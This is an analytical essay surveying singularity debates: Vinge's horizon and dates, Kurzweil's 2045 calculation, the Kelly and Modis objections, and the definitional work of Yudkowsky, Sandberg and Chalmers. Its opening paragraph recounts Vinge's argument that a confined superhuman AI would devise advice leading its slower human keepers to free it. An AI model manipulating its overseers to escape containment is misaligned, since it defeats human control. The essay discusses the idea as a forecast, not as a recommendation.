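His own paper contains a forecast of the chess type. To show that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that the prisoner would, within years of the prisoner's own time, come up with advice that happened to lead to freedom. He didn't say what the advice would be, and the forecast doesn't need it. (The prisoner is only weakly superhuman, but a better mind would presumably find escape easier.)

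Vinge liked to say that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many smart people from thinking past a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

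Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with everything underneath supplying extraordinarily good intuition. On rebuking his fans, he said only that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the change came slowly, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

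Vinge was left with the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for "another few years", and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. These claims are much weaker than the comparison to the centre of a black hole, and much easier to defend.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted the milder wording and said the real disagreement was about speed. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that growth had accelerated for a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of brains, and that computers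 had become vastly faster over the preceding century without much effect on growth.

Neither point is decisive. The first shows that faster thinking isn't necessary for faster growth, which leaves open whether it would be enough. The second had limited force in 1998, when computers did very little of the world's inventing. But Hanson was right that Vinge needed to analyze the question rather than argue by analogy. Vinge's analogy also rests on a single case, the rise of humans.

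### Whose horizon?

A scholar in 1300 who tried to forecast the future would surely have failed well before 2026. If a singularity is simply a date beyond which forecasts fail, the scholar could have placed one before our time, and we would now be living after it. SF Encyclopedia reports a similar view, that some version of the singularity has already happened because past versions of our own culture could not have predicted today's networked life.

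Vinge's reply depends on the difference between failing to foresee something and failing to understand it. A participant in a July 1998 mailing-list discussion pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and took Vinge to mean something worse, an inability even to imagine the possibilities. According to Vinge, the human mind was flexible enough to accommodate earlier horizons. Someone could teach the medieval scholar to use a telephone and eventually explain how it works, which would be impossible with a goldfish.

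Because Vinge's singularity differs from ordinary surprises, failed forecasts are not evidence for it. The evidence would have to be something that people cannot understand even after a patient explanation, and no one can test for that before a superhuman mind exists.

Vinge told Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec, at the 1982 conference, agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity". Moravec said the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to those taking part in it: "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge conceded in 2008 that his claims about unintelligibility may be "a moot point" if people become smarter along the way.

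Vinge had made the same concession ten years earlier, in a message included in Hanson (1998), *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*. He agreed that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly see a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" implies that the same person comes out at the other end. His example was a four-cell embryo that grows into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong.

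That is a good reason to doubt that Moravec would still be Moravec at the top of the curve, but not to expect a break in the curve. The prediction horizon therefore resembles the surface that, in Einstein and Rosen's example, exists below the accelerating rocket only for its crew. The position of a black hole's event horizon, by contrast, doesn't depend on the observer.

An ordinary forecasting horizon also moves forward with the forecaster. Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 discussion, concluded that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it. Vinge tied his horizon to an event, so in his version people do get closer to it. In 2010 he said that people could see no further past it than in 1993, though he thought they might know more about the run-up.

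The speed of the transition determines whether anyone could date it. In a "hard takeoff", it takes perhaps less than 100 hours. Gizmodo quotes a 2008 essay in which Vinge imagines a research group whose experiment works and transforms the world within hours. In a "soft takeoff", the transition takes years or decades, which would make the singularity something like a trend again rather than an event. Vinge allowed that people might then disagree about when it started and finished. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would leave time to plan.

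### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge opened the 1993 paper with a forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". That period ended in March 2023 without any such intelligence. The writer Charles Platt had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge also gave a firmer range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

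The dates came mainly from trends in computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that hardware as powerful as a brain was 10 to 40 years away, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of a brain's power, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second takes 50.

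Vinge stood by his prediction in 2003 and again in 2010, while some of his more impatient fans had formed a "2014 Club", according to *Excerpts from The Spike* (Writings by Ray Kurzweil). In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he also described a future in which nobody works out how to write the software. In that future, huge projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them, and Moore's law ends because demand for better chips dries up. By 2040, old nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

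Vinge based this on a half-serious rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Twenty doublings make hardware about a million times more powerful, but under this rule the twentieth adds no more to the software than the first. Exponential progress in chips would therefore produce only linear progress in what they can do. In his 2003 notes, Vinge called the underlying problem of software complexity the strongest argument against the singularity.

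Vinge sketched three long-term futures that could follow what he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". These were a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a golden age with a smaller, richer population, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

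The list of symptoms is the most useful part because it gives people something to check before 2030. In 1998 Vinge had suggested watching how programmers work. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on failure. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. This was an excellent prediction, since engineers now build the leading AI systems by training large neural networks whose behaviour they can't fully predict, rather than by writing them line by line. Demand for chips has also soared.

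As of December 2026, the window has just over four years left. Vinge died in 2024, before the results that the mathematician Klainerman (2026) describes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after using as many as 10,000 AI agents. Hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts followed in October.

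Klainerman doesn't think Vinge's singularity is close. Some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for instance, has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its underlying language model. But these systems pursue objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. He compares the task to making a living cell from simple chemicals. In seventy years, researchers have produced many of the components but have never got them to sustain one another.

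His question is a fair one for anybody who predicts a runaway. It is less of a problem for Vinge's dates, which are for the first superhuman intelligence, not for any successors it might design. By the definition Vinge used in 2007 and 2010, a superhuman intelligence surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no system does that yet. The phrase in the 1993 paper, "greater than human intelligence", doesn't specify that it must be superior in every dimension, and AI systems now solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. An arrival before the end of 2030 looks far more plausible now than it did when Vinge reaffirmed the range in 2010, though people may not agree on whether it has happened.

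## Kurzweil's date, and Kelly's objection that it is always near

The period Vinge predicted for the singularity ends in 2030. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books made the singularity famous, puts it in 2045 and means something different by the word. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines it as a future period when technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil doesn't count the arrival of machines as intelligent as people as the singularity, and he expected those machines by the end of the 2020s, about fifteen years earlier.

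The same book also describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology, and as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. When a character in the book asks how she will know the singularity is coming, Kurzweil tells her she'll have a million e-mails in her in-box. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he says the singularity begins when people without enhanced brains can no longer follow technical progress. A LessWrong post, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, calls his definition vaguer than earlier ones, which is fair.

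### Where 2045 comes from

The date comes from a calculation about computer hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs step by step:

1. Kurzweil takes a human brain to be worth 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and all living people together to be worth about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year it adds about 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
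3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The hardware added in one year is then a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

Kurzweil thought the second step wasn't a profound enough change to count as the singularity, but the third was. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why a billion should be the threshold, or why matching the whole human race wouldn't be disruptive enough.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Between the second and third steps, the computing that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold in about 13 years, which means it doubles every five months. But Kurzweil says elsewhere that computing power doubles about once a year, and that a billionfold rise takes 30 years. At that rate, the third step would come in the early 2060s.

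Kurzweil expected growth in computing to speed up, because cheaper computing attracts more money for improving it. He called this "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. In *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary selection of his essays, he says that computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950, and about one year by the time he wrote.

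Growth in computing per dollar hasn't kept speeding up. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that the singularity is on schedule. But that is a doubling every 16 months, and doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. *The Prophet*, a profile of Kurzweil in The New Republic, puts the increase over 80 years at 20 quadrillion times, or a doubling every 18 months. So growth since 2005 has been close to the long-run average, and at this pace a billionfold rise takes 40 years. Better software may make up some of the difference, but the calculation behind the 2045 date was about hardware.

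Kurzweil has kept the date but changed the event. The 2005 calculation was about how much computing the world would make in a year, which the world could make without anyone connecting it to a brain. In the 2024 book, the singularity is a merger with AI, in which people connect their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, attributes the same claim to him, along with a forecast that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a person can.

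### "Always near"

*The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, is the writer Kevin Kelly's reply to Kurzweil's book. Among other objections, Kelly argues that superhuman AI might not bring the immortality Kurzweil hoped for, because high intelligence alone may not be enough to overcome death quickly. People may also not be smart enough to build such an AI. Kelly says a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than its own. People might be able to build a mind like theirs but not a much better one.

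Kelly's mathematical objection is that an exponential curve has no knee. He reproduces drawings by Philip Winston in which progress turns vertical 30 years from now. When the curve is extended by another ten years, that stretch looks flat beside a new vertical one. People at any time in the past could have drawn the same picture and concluded that the singularity was close, so Kelly calls it a mirage that moves with the observer.

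Kelly is right that the shape of an exponential curve can't give anyone a date, but a hyperbola can, because it reaches infinity at a finite time. Von Foerster's population formula puts doomsday in about 2027 whether the curve is viewed from Charlemagne's time or Napoleon's, and that date would not have seemed near in either period.

An exponential can also pass a particular level on a particular date. Kurzweil tells a story about a man whose lake has lily pads that double in number every few days. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. No point on the curve is special, but the lake fills on a particular date because it has a definite size. The year 2045 is likewise the date when computing passes a chosen level, so Kelly's argument doesn't refute it. The argument does refute Kurzweil's claim in the same book that technology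 is reaching the "knee of the curve".

### The countdown chart

Kelly also attacked "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's book that plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, but only 14 separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points fall roughly on a straight line.

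The line stopped about 30 years short of the present. When Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended it, it pointed to a singularity in 2006. This is strange because the line requires each gap between milestones to be roughly half of the time remaining until the present. If one milestone happened a year ago, the next came six months ago, the one after that came three months ago, and the thirteenth after the first came about an hour ago.

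Kelly claimed that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists 28 milestones that can be used to check this. Theodore Modis is a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in his book. The table gives each gap between milestones as a share of the time remaining until the chart's "present". If that share stays about the same, the chart's line is straight.

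| Milestone | Years to the next one | Share of time left, chart drawn in 1800 | Share of time left, chart drawn in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 52% | 50% |
| Democracy | 997 | 45% | 41% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 73% | 63% |
| Renaissance | 316 | 93% | 59% |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | – | 55% |
| Modern physics | 50 | – | 50% |
| DNA, transistor | 45 | – | 90% |

Kelly's claim holds up well. On both charts, the share is about half for most milestones, and the last gap takes up nearly all the time left.

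His explanation is less accurate, because he treats the straight line as a sign of exponential growth. If each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time remaining, milestones arrive at a rate inversely proportional to that time, which is hyperbolic rather than exponential. The chart therefore has a finite-time singularity, but its date is whichever year the author counts back from.

If history were heading for a singularity in 2045, the older milestones couldn't show it. An event 10,000 years before 2000 is 10,045 years before 2045, and the two positions are almost the same on a logarithmic axis. Only the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge, could distinguish the two dates.

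Modis suggests that the acceleration might be an illusion, because people remember more events from recent times than from distant ones. When someone told him he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now will know what the Internet was. This bias in memory could explain the straight line even if the pace of history had not changed.

Kurzweil argues in his defence that 15 lists of milestones, from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, show the same trend. But Modis, who collected the data, says that only 12 of the lists were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another had no dates until he added them. Even independent lists could all favour recent events.

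### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that nobody can extend a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, and that the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated. He's right about the mathematics, but the defence is odd because the chart's title, "Countdown to Singularity", suggests that it was also about a future event.

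Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same at every point, but said that its consequences differ. This is the lily-pad argument again, and it's a good one. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, on a curve of the same shape, and that growth changed the world.

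Kurzweil also said that by "singularity" he didn't mean a point of infinity, as in mathematics. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, though people can still work out something about what lies beyond. The 2005 book likewise says that growth rates will stay finite, and the 2024 book repeats this and calls the term a metaphor.

This is easy to miss because Kurzweil's 2005 book introduces the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x rising towards infinity, and *Machines of Loving Grace* still explains the name that way in 2025, with the rate of progress as the function that breaks down.

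Kurzweil already held this view in 2003, when he discussed the mathematics with Vinge and Moravec. In Moravec's equations, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil preferred doubly exponential growth, which always stays finite, and doubted that infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

Kurzweil's three rounded figures can't show whether growth is doubly exponential or leads to a finite-time singularity. Doubling times of three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000 lie on a straight line that reaches zero in 2050, which would be the singularity. In doubly exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks by the same proportion in each equal period and never reaches zero. The 16-month doubling time since 2005 fits neither pattern.

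The event horizon is in some ways a better metaphor for Kelly's view than for Kurzweil's. Someone who falls through one notices nothing special, and Kelly's self-described most important objection was that people can't perceive a great transition while living through it. He imagines a caveman announcing that everyone is talking, and a friend asking him whether he has finished that bone. Kurzweil partly agrees. In 2005 he wrote that there would be a break in history from the perspective of people without enhanced brains, and in 2024 he wrote that people will improve their minds quickly enough to adapt. He also told Kelly that the singularity is "not a discrete event".

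Kelly reposted his essay in 2026 with a note saying that the singularity "is always near, and never comes". A reader objected that steady growth can still cause a sudden reorganisation, or phase transition, much as steady cooling turns water to ice. Kelly conceded that he had confused phase transitions with the intelligence explosion that might lead to one, and said a phase transition could happen "any day now". This concession leaves his argument about exponential curves intact, but it contradicts his claim that the singularity "never comes".

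### Modis and the S-curve

Modis thinks growth will slow long before anything like Kurzweil's singularity. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. By the time the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks most people would then see the difference.

Modis next estimates how much growth remains once a technology begins to seriously affect society, which he takes to be Kurzweil's "knee". For American oil production, he puts this point in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport. Total production had then reached about 7% of its eventual ceiling, so it could still grow about fourteenfold. World population and the number of transistors on a chip give similar or smaller factors. He concludes that the trends in Kurzweil's book can grow at most about fourteenfold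 after their knees, too little to be alarming.

He also saw signs that growth was already slowing. An S-curve fitted the size of the American economy about three times better than an exponential did. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold after 2012 and level off by the late 2020s. He thought society restrains dangerous trends too, and pointed out that annual American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for about six decades while the number of cars grew.

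Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that when one levels off, another takes over. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors were already in portable radios. Modis answers that a series of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that there is a final limit but expects it to matter only after the singularity.

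Computing per dollar has risen 11,200-fold since 2005, when Kurzweil thought technology was reaching the knee. That is 800 times the most Modis allowed after the knee. Modis's forecast for transistors is separate, since computing can get cheaper without more transistors on each chip. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that a process can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. He supports this with the example of a tree seedling, which a rabbit can eat while it is small. But computers can change society at a level unrelated to how powerful they could eventually become.

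His Internet forecast did badly too. In 2005 he expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, though he allowed for another wave of growth later. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected most of the world's people.

Modis is surely right that growth in a finite world must level off eventually. But the early part of an S-curve shows very little about how high it will go, as his own population curves demonstrate. The one fitted to data since 1900 is already flattening, while the one fitted to data since the time of Christ rises to 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700.

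He also fitted two curves to the 28 milestones. On the first, an S-curve, the next milestones come in 2033 and 2078. On the second, which he calls exponential, the amount of change grows exponentially with the number of milestones, not with time. Each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. The next milestones on this curve come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and change becomes infinite by about 2023. Modis warned that this date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

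Nothing became infinite in 2023. The S-curve also looks doubtful, because large language models seem at least as important as some of the milestones on his list, and they arrived about ten years before 2033. Modis could reply that it's too early to tell, as he also thought about Facebook.

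## Attempts by Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Chalmers to sort the definitions

Kurzweil, Kelly and Modis were partly talking past each other, because "singularity" had several meanings by then. In a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed these ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

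### Yudkowsky's three schools

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own progress, but people expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

Vinge represents the event horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is completely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent.

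Yudkowsky places himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process would then produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reached any physical limit.

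The threshold at one is sharp. If each improvement sets off 0.99 others, a single improvement leads to 100 in all and the process dies out. If each sets off 1.01, the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000. This growth is exponential in the number of rounds, so even the strong claim does not imply a finite-time singularity unless the rounds also get shorter fast enough.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can make such predictions, while the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that they will be wrong because progress will have far outpaced the old curve. Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 has the same problem, since he expects human-level machines by 2029 and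 then extrapolates for another 16 years.

The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict. Under the event horizon definition, no one can predict what happens after the first superhuman mind appears, but the intelligence explosion is a prediction that such minds will quickly improve themselves up to the limits of physics. The two are compatible if only the minds' particular moves are unpredictable, as with a strong chess player.

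Yudkowsky wanted each school of thought on the singularity to have premises and a conclusion, and he thought most other definitions lacked them. His example is an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. Ulam's sentence about von Neumann would not meet his standard either, because it gives no reason to think that a singularity is coming.

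### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg collected nine meanings in his 2009 survey and matched them with mathematical models. The last column of the table shows whether the models he reviewed for each meaning have a finite-time singularity.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology | In some models |
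| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | In some models |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | No models found |
| D. Superintelligence | Its emergence, by whatever route | No |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | No |
| F. Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation | In some models |
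| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off, then causes a crisis | Yes |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | No |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinitely fast in a finite time | By definition |

Infinite progress is the only definition that requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg says few people, if any, find it plausible. The possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicts an infinite amount of information in the final collapse of the universe. The collapse takes a finite time as measured by a clock but an infinite time for the minds inside it, so for them nothing comes after it. Sandberg regretted the word "singularity" because it led people to assume that every version involved an infinity and to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

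Ulam's sentence best fits the phase transition category, since it describes accelerating change leading to a point where human affairs can't continue in their present form. But Sandberg doesn't assign it to a category.

Some of these meanings don't require acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine ability rises at a steady rate and overtakes human ability, which stays constant. Suppose people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year. The machines score below every person for more than 42 years, then cross the whole human range in five. This could look like a sudden jump to anyone who pays attention only when machines are near the human level.

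The different meanings also give very different dates. One study of the history of physics placed the field's inflexion point in 1925, so by meaning H the singularity in physics has already happened. Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, based on only five data points. It gives mindsteps in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045. Each gap is a quarter as long as the last, so the formula puts infinitely many mindsteps before the end of 2053.

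Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world economic output as three exponential modes separated by two phase transitions, and this fitted the data better than a hyperbola did. The modes seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry, and have doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Another speed-up of the same size would reduce the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, but growth would still be exponential.

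Economists often choose equations that rule out infinities in advance. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for instance, considered models in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. They required that knowledge never become infinite in a finite time and never have been zero at a finite time in the past. The first rule excludes exponents above 1 and the second excludes exponents below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg sees no reason why such a simple model should have to hold for all time. The second rule is especially odd because it excludes even linear growth.

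Sandberg thought the most solid result was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also found strong support for the idea that growth would become extremely fast if people could cheaply copy minds, as AI or simulated brains. So he suggested watching for feedback loops with increasing returns and progress towards copyable minds as possible signs of an accelerating-change singularity.

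Sandberg is much less impressed by attempts to date a singularity from historical data. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) calls the usefulness of fitting models to such data "debatable". People who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that have one. These fits also provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to result from a long-running trend.

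The worst gap was in the theory of the intelligence explosion, where Sandberg found "a notable lack of models". Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, which he files under A, B and I, don't fill it because they describe the growth of computing power, knowledge and the number of researchers. A model of the intelligence explosion would need to bound how capable superhuman minds could be and how fast they could improve, which Sandberg thought might be the hardest problem in the field.

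### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers chose one meaning and tried to make the argument for it as explicit as possible. By "singularity" he means Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

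1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. Each step of his argument has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers deliberately chose long periods. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a forecast that already looks too cautious.

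Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods are hard to extend to make something better. Chalmers observes that sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Likewise, a more accurate simulation of a brain only matches that brain more closely. Engineers can extend machine learning, however, by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer.

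The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is also better, by at least the same proportion, at designing other intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, 49 such steps are enough.

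Chalmers's argument doesn't require infinitely many steps or a date. Forty-nine steps are enough, so the argument still works if the thesis fails at the fiftieth, and the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system. He expects the steps to be quick because the machines will run on fast hardware, but he doesn't add up their lengths, as one does with the series of halving times.

The argument fails without the proportionality thesis, because the gains could keep shrinking until intelligence levels off, as Good's argument also allowed. The thesis also requires a numerical scale of intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one.

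### Objections to the proportionality thesis

Chalmers gives only a little evidence for the thesis. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes this example in two ways. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms are right,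 and they leave the thesis with almost no direct support.

The philosopher David Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas tend to get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued because companies devoted far more people and money to the research. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times faster.

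These figures show that progress requires more and more research, but they don't rule out an explosion. In an explosion the supply of research also grows, as it did for chips, and the outcome depends on whether the supply grows faster than the amount required.

Thorstad's evidence on performance is weaker. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Whether this counts as slow progress depends on the scale, a problem Chalmers had already conceded.

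Chalmers also answered 26 commentaries on his article. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least a certain size, so McDermott would have to show that such steps won't keep coming. This is correct but doesn't settle much, because people disagree about whether they will. His better reply is that even if intelligence levels off, machines could still gain from speed and numbers, and that a being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be far beyond us.

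Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because culture and rising IQ scores would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers pointed out that a rise of three IQ points per decade gives 90 points in 300 years, which would amount to AI+ at best.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley parodied Good's argument. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a 10% better teacher may not produce 10% better teachers, and that the human brain limits what anyone can learn. Proportionality therefore seems to fail for teaching, and people who believe in an intelligence explosion have to explain why designing machines is different. The limit on brains is a decent explanation, because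 designers can change a machine's architecture.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it. He thought a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent an explosion, either because people choose not to build such machines or the machines choose not to build successors.

### More intelligent on what scale?

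All these arguments require a way to compare the intelligence of different systems. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), seem to treat intelligence as a one-dimensional property. They also seem to assume that intelligent agents are "well-ordered in the mathematical sense", and neither discusses intelligence at any length.

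"Well-ordered" is slightly too strong. It means that any two members of a set can be put in order and that every group of them has a lowest member. Only the first condition matters here, but even that is demanding. Suppose intelligence consists of ten unrelated abilities, and one agent counts as more intelligent than another only if it is better at all ten. The chance that two agents picked at random can be ranked is then 1 in 512.

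People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why many psychologists speak of general intelligence. But Chalmers agrees that the same needn't be true of machines. Good avoided the problem of weighting abilities by requiring his machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, so it would rank higher under any weighting. His definition doesn't help us rank a machine that is far ahead of people at some activities and behind at others.

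Bostrom had earlier faced the charge that he treated intelligence as the speed of calculation. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he replies that he used processing power only to estimate the hardware needed to replicate human thought. This answers the charge but doesn't provide another measure of intelligence.

Chalmers has a version of his argument that does not use the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability, G, that machines can use to build successors with more G, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises if G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build machines with more G than they have, G explodes and H rises with it.

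This is a good answer to Müller, because programming ability is much easier to rank than intelligence. But nobody can assume that other abilities will improve with it. Chalmers finds a link with G more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. A machine could also lack an ability and still be good at building other machines that have it.

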